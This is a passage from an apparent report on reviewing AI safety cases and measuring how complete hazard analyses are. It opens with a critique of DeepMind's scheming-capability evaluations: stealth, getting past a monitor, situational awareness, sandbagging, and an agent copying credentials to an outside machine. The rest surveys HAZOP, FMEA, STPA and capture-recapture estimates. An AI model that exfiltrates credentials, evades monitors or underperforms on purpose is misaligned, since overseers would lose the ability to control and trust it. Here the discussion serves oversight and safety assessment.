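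Someone who knew nothing about language models could have found these accidents, but only after noticing that an argument about AI depended on a claim about people. This is easier to notice when the developer lists its claims one by one, as DeepMind did.

The mistaken-access finding resembles the hospital example, in which the agent had a password it did not need. In one of the reviewers' scenarios, a safety researcher tests an agent with a privileged account and an open internet connection, and the agent copies credentials to a computer outside the company. The agent needs skill at hacking and planning to do this, while stealth and situational awareness are helpful but not required. So the harm could happen even if DeepMind's tests were entirely accurate.

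### How well the tests supported the claims

The reviewers rated the evidence in words, from strong support to evidence against. They found moderate support for the narrow claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not reliably show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's tasks, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked the stealth that would matter in real use. Their ratings for situational awareness followed the same pattern.

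| Ability | Claim about the tests | Claim about real use |
|---|---|---|
| Stealth | Moderate support | Weak support |
| Situational awareness | Moderate support | Weak support |

Nine of the eleven awareness tests required the model to notice that it could not finish a task without changing a configuration file, so the reviewers count only about three distinct tests. A model might also fail for reasons other than a lack of awareness, such as giving up too easily or using its tools badly. Most of the tests covered a single session, so they would miss awareness that builds up over many sessions.

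Two of the five stealth tests, on covering tracks and on getting past a monitor, provided most of the useful evidence. A third test produced contrary evidence, because models swayed people's decisions without detection 35–56% of the time. However, the reviewers thought this test measured persuasion more than stealth.

Anyone who reads the descriptions can see that nine tests involve the same kind of file, but deciding whether failure on them means anything in a real deployment takes experience with AI tests. Two members of the team did this part. They found that it made them examine the evidence from different angles, but that the ratings themselves "were not directly useful". The review recommends this step only if time permits.

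### The three counter-cases

In each counter-case, the reviewers challenged a necessary part of DeepMind's argument rather than trying to show that Gemini would cause severe harm.

**The tests cannot support the conclusion.** The reviewers object that the range of tests was narrow and that DeepMind did not rule out deliberate underperformance by the model. They add that testing alone cannot demonstrate the failure probability of around one in a billion that safety engineers typically want for systems that could cause severe harm. By a standard rule of thumb, showing with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below one in a billion takes about three billion trials without a failure.

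**Human oversight may be too weak.** DeepMind did not say who reviews the model's work, how quickly they can intervene, or who can switch the model off. A model also works faster than an employee, produces more than people can read, and may run as many copies with the same faults. The reviewers built on doubts DeepMind had raised itself, and added that tired or hurried staff tend to trust a machine's output.

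**Testing the model is not enough.** Even good tests don't show whether the company will release the same version, whether anyone has checked the testing software, whether managers will resist commercial pressure, or whether the staff are competent. The swapped version in the invented company example illustrates the first problem.

The third counter-case takes the least knowledge of AI to write, and a board member with experience in another industry might write a better one than a machine-learning researcher would. It is also the least fair to DeepMind, because a paper about tests of two abilities need not describe how the company is run. The reviewers acknowledge that they applied the standards of a release decision to what may have been a research paper. As with the gaps found with STECA in published documents, DeepMind may have had internal arrangements that it did not publish.

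### What the structured steps added to a first reading

Each reviewer began by reading the case and writing down doubts. By the time they compared notes, they had noticed many of the problems they later developed in detail, and they could see that the case was incomplete. No single reviewer had found everything, and those with more experience of AI, AI testing and safety assurance found more.

The structured work made these doubts specific, and so harder for a developer to dismiss. A general worry that the tests were narrow became a count of nine out of eleven. A worry about oversight became two named accidents and a list of what DeepMind had left out. The reviewers also read the sources DeepMind cited and found that one described alignment failures DeepMind had not mentioned, which can occur without situational awareness.

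Working in a structured way also made the team lose some ideas. At the end they reread their first notes and found a few significant points that nobody had followed up. One was that DeepMind had asked whether the model could scheme but not whether it tended to. Another was that a model doesn't need stealth if nobody is effectively watching it. An overseer should keep the first notes and reread them before writing the final report.

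This was not a controlled comparison. The reviewers had studied CAE and Assurance 2.0 the week before their first reading, so that reading had some structure, and they did not count how many doubts came from each stage. Bloomfield, who co-invented the method, helped design the review and co-wrote it, so its favourable view of the method is not independent.

The team also had expertise in safety assurance, AI governance, machine learning and AI testing, although some members had not worked on safety cases before. They expect that most successful teams would need similar skills. So although the review is good evidence that outsiders with little access can find real weaknesses, it is much weaker evidence that people without model expertise could do so alone.

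An overseer with a week could still follow the first part of the process. Four people could spend a day learning the notation, each read the case alone the next day, and use the rest of the week to define its terms and look for counter-examples. They would need to hire someone to judge the tests.

### How small doubts add up

Barrett, Fox and colleagues studied how confident a reader can be in a conclusion that depends on many uncertain claims. They examined a small part of a safety case about cyberattacks, the claim that a company could detect a new kind of attack and take its AI offline within seven days. The company would have one day to detect the attack, five to revise its safety case and one to shut the system down.

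This part of the case had seven uncertain components. Three were the claims about detecting, revising and shutting down, given their evidence. Three were side-claims about that evidence, such as that a drill resembled a real emergency. The last was that the three stages would follow one another without delay. All seven have to be true, so if each has a 99.3% chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that the conclusion holds is

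0.993^7 ≈ 0.95

At that level, one such conclusion in 20 would be wrong. With the less generous figures they used as an illustration, including 60% for detecting every new attack within a day, the result was only about 20%. A complete safety case has many more than seven components.

*Independence* means that learning whether one component is true tells you nothing about the others. This is unlikely here, because the same people and budget may support detection, revision and shutdown, so a company that is bad at one may be bad at all three. Barrett, Fox and colleagues recognise this problem. They also discuss a more cautious method, which adds up the doubts:

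1 − 7 × 0.007 ≈ 0.95

Contrary to what they say, this method does not assume independence, because its result is a minimum that holds however the components are related. Independence therefore makes little difference when every component is very likely to be true, but it matters a great deal when the components are weaker. If each has an 80% chance of being true, the product is about 21%, but the real figure could be anywhere from 0 to 80%.

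Both methods give a developer a lower figure for stating more side-claims, even if the case is more honest. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend using such figures only to compare versions of an argument or to find its weak points. Barrett, Fox and colleagues cite interviews with 19 practitioners, of whom 13 had a negative view of numerical methods and one had a positive view.

Wrongly assuming that tests are independent is more dangerous when a developer uses the number of tests as evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has the ability being tested for and each test has a 50% chance of missing it. Eleven independent tests would all miss it with probability 0.5^11, or about one in 2,000. If only three of the tests are really distinct, as the reviewers concluded about DeepMind's awareness tests, the probability is 0.5^3, or one in eight. An overseer told that a model failed eleven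 tests should ask whether a single flaw could have invalidated all of them.

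## What structured methods miss: the evidence

Researchers can't directly calculate how complete a hazard analysis is, because nobody knows how many hazards exist. Instead, they compare a team's list with another source, such as a second team's list or a record of accidents.

Two teams can agree in these comparisons and still miss most of the hazards. If a process has 100 hazards and both teams find the same 40, they agree perfectly but have both missed 60. Disagreement is more informative because it limits the share that either team could have found. If one team finds 40 hazards and the two teams together find 65, the first team has found at most 40 out of 65, or 62%. The true figure is lower if there are hazards that neither team found.

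| Comparison | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Two teams using the same method | How far the result depends on who is in the room | Both teams may have the same blind spot |
| Two methods on the same system | Whether one method turns up hazards that the other does not | The people and the time available often differ too |
| A team's list and reported incidents | Whether the team left out things that do happen | People report few incidents, and the worst ones may not have happened yet |
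| A desk analysis and an inspection of the finished system | What nobody can find from the documents | The inspectors miss things as well |

Operating history is least useful for checking whether a study has missed a rare disaster. A plant with a one in 1,000 chance of a particular accident each year has about a 98.5% chance of running for 15 years without it, whether or not anybody has thought of it. Rushton, Gowers and colleagues make this point in *Hazard and Operability Study of Offshore Installations* about oil and gas platforms, where some operators argued that years of trouble-free running made a late HAZOP unnecessary.

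### Two workshops at one clinic

Potts and colleagues, who timed SWIFT and a healthcare version of FMEA at a warfarin clinic, also compared in detail the risks found with each. Each method had its own group of three pharmacists, an administrator and a software developer. The groups had the same leaders and worked from the same diagram of the clinic's tasks, but had no contact with each other. The SWIFT group listed 61 risks, and the FMEA group, which had nearly three times as long, listed 72.

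Two researchers then went through both lists looking for matches.

| | SWIFT list | FMEA list |
|---|---|---|
| Risks on the list | 61 | 72 |
| The other group also found it | 17 | 16 |
| The other group found part of it | 11 | 14 |
| The other group did not find it | 33 | 42 |

The numbers of full matches differ slightly because a broad risk on one list sometimes covered two narrower ones on the other. Even if every partial match counts as a full one, each group found less than half of the other's risks. On that assumption, the two lists together contain a little over 100 risks, so the SWIFT group found at most about 59% of all the existing risks and the FMEA group at most about 69%.

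The overlap varied widely between steps. For obtaining a blood test result, each group listed five risks, and four of them matched. For scheduling appointments, one group listed five risks and the other listed 13, and none fully matched. Obtaining a test result is a narrower task, which may be why the groups listed mostly the same risks for it.

The groups also disagreed about the serious risks. The FMEA group gave its highest rating to 12 of the risks it wanted to pursue. The SWIFT group found five of these in part and missed the other seven completely, including writing down the wrong dose and failing to make sure that the patient understood a new dose. Yet all five people in the SWIFT workshop, and four of the five in the FMEA workshop, said their workshop had identified the most serious hazards. An overseer should therefore give little weight to a team's own impression that it has covered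 everything important.

Both groups also left out things that people at the clinic already knew. Their lists largely omitted poor communication with family doctors and other services, although investigations of past incidents had pointed to it. They also largely omitted the choice and checking of the machines that measure how fast blood clots, which the clinic's governance board had discussed at length. Nobody in either workshop mentioned hygiene or the safe handling of needles.

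Potts and colleagues trace several of these omissions to the diagram, which covered only work under the clinic's direct control. The most serious risks seemed to arise when patients moved between services, so the diagram excluded them before either workshop began. Both teams shared this blind spot, and the researchers would not have noticed it by looking only at the overlap between the lists.

The experiment cannot show whether the methods, the people or the time caused the disagreement, because all three differed. Nine of the ten participants wanted more time. Deciding what counts as a match also takes judgement. When the two researchers first compared the lists, they agreed with each other only moderately, scoring 0.48 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

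### Hospital FMEAs and earlier incidents

A 2009 study by Shebl, Franklin and Barber removed one of these uncertainties by having two teams use the same method, FMEA. The teams, from two English teaching hospitals, each analysed how staff prescribe, give and monitor the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. According to Potts and colleagues' summary, the teams drew similar maps of the process, but only a few risks appeared on both lists, and the teams rated the severity of those differently. Some of the disagreement may reflect real differences between the hospitals, but much of it probably came from differences in who was on each team.

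The same researchers later checked the two teams' lists against the hospitals' incident reports (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012, *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*). They found 52 reports about the two drugs from a three-year period, 22 of which fell within the scope of the FMEAs. The teams had listed the type of failure involved in 13 of the 22, or 59%. Seven of the nine they missed were omitted doses, the most common type of report. In the other two, someone had prescribed the drug by the wrong route.

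All these incidents happened before or around the time the teams began meeting in 2009, so the result doesn't measure how well the teams could predict future incidents. The teams had failed to list something that colleagues in their own hospitals had reported several times. A HAZOP team would probably have found it within minutes by applying the guide word NO, although nobody ran a HAZOP of the same process to check. FMEA, as these teams used it, had no fixed prompt like NO.

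The 59% figure does not measure how complete the teams' lists were, because the teams missed only two types of failure, one of which happened to be common. With only 22 incidents, the figure could also have been much higher or lower by chance. Incident reports are also a poor test of completeness. Shebl and colleagues cite research in which a hospital's reporting system picked up about 6% of the harmful events found by reviewing patients' records. The incidents they could match to the FMEA lists had caused minor harm at worst, so a team could have listed every one of them and still missed the failures that kill people.

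The researchers also tried to show the results to 56 health professionals who had been invited to join the teams but had not taken part. Only three replied, all senior doctors. One pointed out that the teams had left out important failures, such as not checking for allergies and not recording the patient's weight and age. A single reply proves little, but the check took almost no effort. An overseer could similarly ask a few testers who were not at the company's hazard workshop to read its list, and compare the list with the company's incident log.

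### Fault trees, FMEA and STPA

A better method might help when different teams find different hazards. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) tested this in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* with 21 students at the University of Stuttgart, randomly divided into three groups of seven. Each group used fault trees, FMEA and STPA once each, on three different systems: train doors, anti-lock brakes and a collision-warning system for aircraft. Every group used every method, and every method was used on every system, which makes the test fairer than comparing two groups that use one method each.

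The students had about two hours of training in each method and up to two hours to apply it. They had to write safety requirements for the software, such as keeping the doors shut while the train is moving. The researchers then compared the results with the total from all three methods.

| Method | Average share of all requirements | Average share of types of requirement | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
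| Fault trees | 23% | 40% | 88 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 63% | 94 minutes |
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |

STPA did best, and the differences in the first column were statistically significant. But the three shares in that column add up to 100%, so either no two methods ever produced the same requirement, which is unlikely, or the total includes duplicates. If it includes duplicates, the column shows only which method produced the longest lists. Either way, the column doesn't show that STPA found 44% of the requirements that matter, because nobody knows how many all three methods missed.

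The students using STPA produced about 36% more requirements than with FMEA, but they also took 23% more time, which partly explains their longer lists. The types in the second column came partly from a classification by Leveson, who developed STPA, so STPA was likely to do well on them. The experiment is still some evidence that beginners with enough time list more items, and more varied ones, with STPA.

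The *STPA Primer* makes the much stronger claim that STPA identifies every cause that other techniques do, and more. This would be false if another method found even one cause that a competent STPA analysis missed. Even if the claim is true of the method in principle, an overseer receives the work of particular analysts, and Hulme and colleagues found that analysts' results vary.

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner also describe a 2014 comparison by Leveson and colleagues on an aircraft's wheel brakes. STPA identified hazards that the standard aviation process had omitted, especially ones involving software, human factors and operations, which fits the reasoning behind STPA. But Leveson invented STPA, and the comparison was a single case study, so it is better evidence of which kinds of hazard the older methods neglect than of how many hazards STPA misses.

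The Electric Power Research Institute, which works for electricity companies and had less at stake, was more cautious. It compared FMEA, HAZOP, fault trees and STPA as ways to find hazards in the digital controls of nuclear power plants, and concluded that no single method in its current form could deal with all the hazards. It suggested combining two existing methods instead of inventing another. Engineers at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory, later combined STPA with fault trees.

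### A distillation plant from drawings to start-up

Combining methods had worked well in an earlier Danish project, one of the few attempts to measure how completely such methods find hazards. Taylor, Hansen and colleagues (1982), in *Risk analysis of a distillation unit*, followed a small chemical plant from its first drawings to its first days of operation. The plant separated methanol, which is poisonous and flammable, from another product. The team applied one method after another and counted how many of the roughly 200 significant hazards visible in the plant's diagrams it had found at each stage.

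| Method added | Running total of hazards found | Working time |
|---|---|---|
| HAZOP | 35% | 25 hours |
| Action error analysis | 99% | 45 hours |
| Hazard tree, a checklist based on about 2,000 past accidents | 99.5% | Under 2 hours |
| Safety officer's checks | 100% | 24 hours |

HAZOP's figure is poor mostly because the team carried out the study before anyone had written the operating procedures, and applied it only to vessels and pipes. Such a study would not identify a valve that an operator forgets to close. In an *action error analysis*, the team takes each step of the procedure and asks what would happen if the operator did it too early, too late, for too long, on the wrong object or not at all. This closely resembles applying guide words to a procedure, as in the release example. The lesson for an overseer is to examine what people do as well as what the equipment does.

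The final figure is 100% only because the researchers assumed that they had found every hazard by the end. Engineers found about 20 of the hazards only when they inspected and started the finished plant, so all the desk work together had found about 90%. One valve was the wrong way round, but it looked correct, and several engineers examined it several times before anyone noticed. Elsewhere, hot water from a drain would have hit a nearby pipe and splashed the operator, which nobody could have seen from the drawings.

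Even 90% is probably too high. Taylor and colleagues wrote immediately after the plant started up, called their work a "Half Term Report", and said that only several years of operation would show how well the analysis had worked. The people who counted the results had also carried out the analyses.

They distinguished two meanings of completeness: the share of hazards found, which is the meaning used here, and the share of total risk found, measured as expected loss. Suppose nine hazards each cost a company an average of $1,000 a year and a tenth hazard costs an average of $1 million a year. A team that finds the first nine has found 90% of the hazards but less than 1% of the risk. None of the hospital or student experiments measured the share of risk found, which usually matters more to an overseer.

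A team could also reach a high score by listing every hazard imaginable. Taylor and colleagues therefore measured *discrimination*, the share of the listed hazards that turned out to be real, and put it at about 90%. Programs that automate HAZOP have sometimes done far worse. Pasman and Rogers, in *HAZOP: Our Primary Guide in the Land of Process Risks*, report that only about 10–30% of one program's scenarios were correct and useful, although the developers of other programs claim much better results. *Process hazard analysis, hazard identification and scenario definition* (Cameron, Mannan and colleagues, 2017), which Pasman and Rogers co-wrote, later concluded that attempts to partly automate HAZOP were still not fully satisfactory. These programs worked from fixed rules or stored cases, so their record is weak evidence about today's language models.

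A paper checklist seemed to help the Danish team. The team recorded nine problems in the distillation equipment in its first HAZOP, which covered an earlier design. It recorded 19 in a later study of similar equipment, using forms with common causes printed on them. Some of the improvement surely came from having done the first study. Taylor and colleagues noticed that the printed causes were most useful late in a long session, when people had run out of patience and ideas. That fits the earlier advice to withhold checklists until reviewers have written down their own ideas.

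### Seven teams and one ammonia store

The most encouraging evidence comes from a European project that ran from 1998 to 2001. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) reports that seven professional teams from six countries analysed the same ammonia store, which held up to 15,000 tonnes in one refrigerated tank. Some teams started from a possible accident and worked back to its causes. Others used HAZOP or SWIFT, or relied on checklists and national standards. Their scenarios differed substantially in detail, but all seven teams identified the most important hazardous events.

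This suggests that experienced people are unlikely to miss the main dangers of a familiar kind of plant, whichever method they use. But there was no independent list to check against, so the judgement of which events were most important was the project's own. The teams also visited the site together and received the same answers to their questions, which would tend to make their results more alike.

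A more serious difficulty for an AI overseer is that the industry has handled ammonia for a long time. A competent engineer knows before the analysis starts that a pipe can break, a hose can come loose or a tank can burst. Frontier AI has a much shorter history of accidents, so there are fewer obvious events for every team to find.

The teams agreed far less about numbers. Their estimates of how often a truck's connection to the unloading arm would break or come loose ranged from 1.5 × 10^-7 to 3.7 × 10^-3 a year, a factor of about 25,000. Lauridsen and colleagues also mention an earlier European exercise on system reliability, in which each team's stated margin of error was much narrower than the spread between the teams' estimates. An overseer who receives a list of hazards with a probability for each may reasonably trust the list more than the probabilities.

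### The practitioners' reply

People who run HAZOPs for a living tend to think studies like these underrate the method. The Process Improvement Institute, a consultancy that has led many thousands of HAZOPs, says that one done properly will find most accident scenarios in advance and nearly all the major ones. By "properly" it means with a fully competent leader, expert team members from the plant, reasonably accurate diagrams and procedures, and separate studies of start-up, shutdown and maintenance.

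In a test at several sites, it also had two equally expert teams carry out separate HAZOPs of the same unit. Their findings overlapped by 80%, and each team missed 5% of the major scenarios that the other found.

This result is far better than the clinic's, but it is believable because the clinic's staff were beginners with only a few hours, while these teams knew their plants and their method. But the institute sells HAZOPs, and it does not give the number of sites or scenarios. Two teams of similar engineers may well miss the same things, which the overlap would not reveal. The claim is also hard to disprove, because when a HAZOP fails to predict an accident, somebody can usually find a condition that the team did not meet.

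The institute's own figures show that good HAZOPs are rare. It estimates that 70–80% of major accidents happen outside routine operation, and says that more than 80% of the thousands of HAZOPs it has audited did not properly cover non-routine periods.

A survey by Rushton and colleagues of ten companies operating offshore platforms supports the same conclusion. A large majority had adapted the industry's HAZOP guidelines for their own use. The companies gave uneven attention to start-up, shutdown and maintenance, and the researchers judged some companies' procedures deficient in this respect. In some companies, the engineer in charge of a project decided whether a modification needed a HAZOP at all. Rushton and colleagues object that there is little evidence that small or cheap modifications are less dangerous.

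Some of these companies recorded only the hazards that required action. An outsider reading such a record cannot tell whether the team considered a missing hazard and found the safeguards adequate, or never thought of it. An overseer should ask for the full record, including the prompts that led to no action.

*Oversights and omissions in process hazard analyses* (Kaszniak, 2010) reviews cases from the US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates serious chemical accidents. US law had required hazard analyses for many dangerous processes since the early 1990s. Kaszniak argues that hazards remained "undetected or unappreciated" because companies did not apply the methods or kept misapplying them. This supports the practitioners' view that the method is usually sound and its users are at fault. But the Board looks only at plants that have had accidents, so we cannot tell from its cases how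 often a HAZOP succeeds, or how many hazards well-run HAZOPs have missed that have not yet hurt anybody.

Whether an overseer should blame missed hazards on the method or its users depends on what the overseer is trying to do. Deciding how much to trust a finished analysis requires knowing how well ordinary teams do, since they skip stages and get tired, while improving the next analysis requires knowing exactly what went wrong in the last one.

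### Working out why a hazard was missed

Taylor and colleagues divided the oversights at the distillation plant into those caused by applying a method badly and those the method would have missed however well the team applied it. In a related report, *Completeness and discrimination of hazard analyses*, Taylor (1981) argued that analysts should know which types of hazard they have found and which they have not investigated. Teams also find hazards and then misjudge or fail to fix them. These errors can do as much harm as missing a hazard, though they are not failures of completeness.

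| What went wrong | Example | Question for the developer |
|---|---|---|
| The method could not reveal the hazard | A HAZOP of vessels and pipes did not cover a valve that somebody forgets to close | Which kinds of hazard does your method leave out, and how did you look for those? |
| The diagram left it out | The clinic's diagram stopped at the edge of the service | Who else handles this work before or after you? |
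| The team skipped a stage | Most HAZOPs neglect start-up and maintenance | Which stages did you not examine? |
| The team found it but thought it harmless | The distillation team expected its cooling water to be warm enough | Which hazards did you dismiss, and on what assumption? |
| The team found it but nobody fixed it | A valve could release boiling methanol | Can you show the fix working? |

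The Danish team had considered that the product might freeze in the plant's condenser and block it, but assumed that the cooling water would normally be too warm for this. Once the plant was running, the water was sometimes colder, and blockages more frequent, than the team had expected. The team had identified the hazard but thought it unimportant because they were wrong about the water temperature. An overseer who asked what the team was assuming could have suggested measuring it.

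The methanol valve was more dangerous. In the last days of testing, somebody doing a simple check of the plant's boundary noticed that a single fault in the electronic controller could open the valve at the bottom of the main vessel at any time, even when it was full of boiling methanol. The team then checked its records and found that it had already identified the general problem during design.

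The engineers had made some changes in response, but they hesitated to add a second valve because thick residue might freeze inside it. The note assigning the work was also ambiguous, so the problem was only partly solved. Taylor and colleagues recommend analysing every solution again after choosing it. An overseer can apply this by picking a few hazards marked as closed on a developer's list and asking for a demonstration of each fix.

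## Estimating how many hazards remain unfound

When two teams search separately, the overlap between their lists sets an upper limit on the share of hazards that either team found. With one more assumption, the overlap also gives an estimate of how many hazards both teams missed, which helps an overseer decide whether another search is worthwhile.

### The two-team estimate

Biologists use this method, called *capture-recapture*, to count wild animals. They catch some, mark them, release them, and count how many animals in the next catch are marked. Fewster (2015) explains in *Capture Recapture* that biologists can use the animals they catch to estimate how often they miss one, and therefore how many they probably never caught.

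Suppose two teams look for hazards at the invented company without any contact. Team A finds 40 and Team B finds 30, and 15 hazards are on both lists. Team B therefore found 15 of Team A's 40, or 37.5%. If Team B was equally good at finding the hazards that Team A missed, its 30 hazards are 37.5% of the total, which makes the total 80. The general formula is

total = (found by A × found by B) / found by both

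and here it gives 40 × 30 / 15 = 80. The two lists together contain 40 + 30 − 15 = 55 different hazards, so about 25 remain unseen.

The formula tends to overestimate when the numbers are small, and it fails completely if the lists have nothing in common, because it then divides by zero. A correction by the statistician Douglas Chapman adds one to each count and subtracts one at the end:

(41 × 31) / 16 − 1 ≈ 78

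The margin of error matters more than this correction. The usual formula gives a 95% range of roughly 58 to 99 total hazards, so from 3 to 44 could remain unfound even if every assumption holds.

A third team as good as Team B would find about 37.5% of the 25 unseen hazards, or about nine. The overseer can weigh that against the cost of a third team. The unseen hazards may resemble the ones that only one team found, so if several of those could kill people, the third team is probably worth paying for.

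### Two contractors with the same requirements

Britain's Ministry of Defence had a chance to try this when two contractors competed to supply the same equipment. *Measuring Hazard Identification* (Caseley, Guerra and Froome, 2006) describes how independent safety auditors compared the contractors' hazard lists halfway through the competition and again at the end.

| | Halfway | End |
|---|---|---|
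| Hazards listed by contractor 1 | 46 | 40 |
| Hazards listed by contractor 2 | 40 | 41 |
| On both lists | 22 | 35 |
| Different hazards in total | 64 | 46 |
| Estimated total | 84 | 47 |

The formula's final estimate is that only one hazard was missing. Caseley and colleagues think the improvement may show that the analyses had matured, but there are other possible reasons. The earlier lists included optional features that the ministry later abandoned, and without these the halfway estimate is about 68. A different auditor also matched the lists the second time, without seeing the first auditor's results. This kept the second comparison independent, but an auditor who accepts looser matches will produce a lower estimate from the same lists.

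The contractors also followed the same safety standard and used similar methods, so they could easily have missed the same hazards. I would not tell a minister that one hazard remained. Comparing the lists was still useful because it revealed simple omissions, with one contractor leaving out excessive vibration and the other poor ventilation. The ministry told the winner about some of its potential omissions.

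### How the assumptions fail

The formula underestimates the number of hazards because it leaves out any that neither team could have found, such as those outside a diagram both teams used.

**Easy and hard hazards.** Suppose a process has 100 hazards. Each team has a 90% chance of finding each of 40 easy ones and a 10% chance of finding each of 60 hard ones. On average, each team finds 42 hazards, and 33 are on both lists, nearly all of them easy. The estimate is

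42 × 42 / 33 ≈ 53

The teams have found 51 different hazards and missed 49, nearly all of them hard to find. From what the teams found, only about two would appear to be missing.

The estimate depends on what counts as a match between two lists. One of the Ministry of Defence's contractors wrote "Human error" where the other listed a stressful working environment, inadequate training and inadequate manuals. That could count as one match, three or none. For the two workshops at the warfarin clinic, the formula gives about 150 risks if partial matches count and more than 250 if they do not. Using software to match hazards can make the problem worse. Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, compared hazard analyses by different language models and found that matching by shared words gave match rates 43–61 percentage points lower than matching by meaning.

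The estimate will be too high if matches between the two teams' lists are missed, or if the teams looked for different kinds of hazards. A team of hackers and a team of biologists, for example, will find few of the same hazards however thorough they are. The overseer should therefore have two people check the matches and make sure that both teams looked for the same kinds of hazards. The remaining errors mostly make the estimate too low, so the overseer has good reason to keep looking if it is high but little reason to stop if it is low.

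### How well it works in software inspection

Software engineers have used capture-recapture since 1992 to estimate how many faults remain after several people have inspected a document, according to *Capture recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*. They can test the method's accuracy on documents with a known number of faults.

*Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 1997) tested these estimates on eight requirements documents that professionals at a NASA centre had inspected individually. One document described a cash machine in 17 pages and had 29 known defects. The researchers compared the estimate from every possible group of two or more inspectors with the true number of defects.

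The estimates were usually too low. With fewer than four inspectors, no version of the method was accurate enough to use, and with three, even the best version was typically off by more than 27%. With four or five inspectors, the best versions, which allow some defects to be harder to find than others, were typically off by 5–16%.

Briand and colleagues recommend one called the *jackknife*, which relies on the number of items that only one person found. In its simplest form, for k people, it is

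total = different items found + items found by only one person × (k − 1) / k

If four reviewers list 50 different hazards and 20 of these appear on only one list, the estimate is 50 + 20 × 3/4 = 65.

The lists that reviewers write alone in the first step are well suited to this. That step called for three reviewers, so adding a fourth would be worthwhile. But AI hazards will probably be harder to count than defects in a 17-page document. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, also found that the method underestimates. They improved it with a correction factor based on experience, but an overseer of frontier AI has no comparable experience.

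### Past incidents, planted hazards and the rate of new finds

Three other checks can show whether a search has been too shallow. The simplest is to compare the list with past incidents, which showed that the hospital FMEAs had missed omitted doses. Caseley and colleagues cite Finnish research from 1985 in which HAZOP identified 71% of the hazards that appeared in accident reports. In one case from that research, the most experienced analyst found the fewest hazards.

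Incidents are a poor guide to new or catastrophic hazards. *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (2026) points out that voluntary aviation reports favour events that people noticed and survived. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) compared experts' ranking of security risks in language-model applications with a large collection of incidents. The ranking matched the incidents only weakly, and two threats that worried the experts had almost no public incidents because they were new.

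The overseer can also plant hazards and count how many the team finds. Harlan Mills proposed this for software in 1972, according to Briand and colleagues. Someone adds ten faults to a document and keeps a sealed list of them. If the team finds eight of the ten and 40 real faults, it has presumably found about 80% of the real ones too, so the estimated total of real faults is 40 / 0.8 = 50.

The standard objection is that planted faults are much easier to find than natural ones, which makes this estimate too low as well. Real accidents are a good source of harder faults to plant. For example, the overseer could edit a copy of the invented company's process description to include a safety filter that depends on a single signal and switches itself back on after a person overrides it, much as MCAS did on the 737 MAX. A team that misses this has probably missed real hazards of the same kind.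 The overseer must tell the team afterwards which hazards were planted and remove them from the record, or somebody may try to fix a filter that does not exist.

The third check is to watch how quickly new hazards arrive. Suppose four sessions produce 20, 12, 7 and 4 new hazards. Each session produces about 0.6 times as many as the one before, so if this continues, all later sessions together will produce about

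4 × 0.6 / (1 − 0.6) = 6

more. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* (2014) reports that fitting curves to software defects in this way was less accurate than capture-recapture. The two can also work together. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) treats each batch of bug reports from outside testers as a new capture and updates the estimated total as reports come in. An overseer could do the same after each session.

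New finds also become rarer when people are tired or have used up their prompts. Before trusting a slowdown, the overseer should change the people or the method, for example by bringing in someone new or running a SWIFT after a HAZOP. If the SWIFT produces 15 new hazards, the HAZOP's finds had slowed while at least those 15 remained.

An overseer can reasonably stop searching when new people using a different method find no hazards that could lead to a serious loss. If the deadline comes first, the overseer should record the estimate of remaining hazards and note that it is probably too low.

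### Language models as a second analyst

A language model can produce a second list cheaply. In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) asked four models to produce a complete HAZOP from a diagram of pipes and instruments. One model's worksheets cost about a cent each. All four models' worksheets scored above 86% for similarity to an expert's, but only 19–37% of their scenarios were valid. The similarity score does not measure what share of the expert's hazards the models found.

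Models did better with more help from people. In *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, Nair, Court and colleagues (2026) studied radiotherapy planning software that experts had already analysed twice. Team members used four models to suggest further ways the software could fail.

| Result | Suggestions |
|---|---|
| Meaningless or irrelevant | 44 |
| Duplicates | 67 |
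| New and usable | 79 |
| Total | 190 |

Only three of the 79 passed the threshold for high risk, and all three concerned responsibility. For example, users might assume that the software had already done the checks, or nobody might be assigned to check the outlines it draws on scans. An overseer could ask about both without knowing how the software works. The team counted only hazards that the earlier studies had not found, so its figures don't show how many of the earlier hazards the models would have missed. The team also knew the software well and guided the models through several rounds of questions, so a newcomer might get less from the models.

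The best evidence on how much models recover comes from the search for defeaters in safety cases. *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation* (Viger, 2025) reports on 171 defeaters that a model generated for two safety cases, and on a trial with eight practitioners. About 5% of the generated defeaters were beyond repair, and about 52% were specific about what was wrong, where and why. Practitioners added about 32% of them to their safety cases. In the trial, people alone found about 23% of the defeaters and the model alone found about 30%. If these are shares of one combined list, both found the remaining 47%, so the model recovered about two-thirds of the defeaters that people found (47 of every 70).

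Figures for useful and useless items depend on who is judging. *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner, 2026) reports poor agreement between two experts who scored the same 171 defeaters. In one of the cases, a car's cruise control, the experts' scores for the reasons given for the defeaters agreed slightly less often than chance would predict.

Models need structure for STPA. *Large language models powered system safety assessment* (Kaya, Bovell and Sujan, 2025) found that ChatGPT and Gemini, working alone on STPA and FRAM, failed to analyze the system as a whole or follow up their own earlier answers. *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (Qi, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) had also found ChatGPT unreliable at STPA without human help. But *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) reports that models were effective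 at working through a checklist of unsafe control actions. Tetteh and colleagues go further with a program that creates an empty slot for each way that each control action could be unsafe, and requires the model to fill it or explain why that case does not apply. This prevents the model from skipping a slot, though it can still fill one badly.

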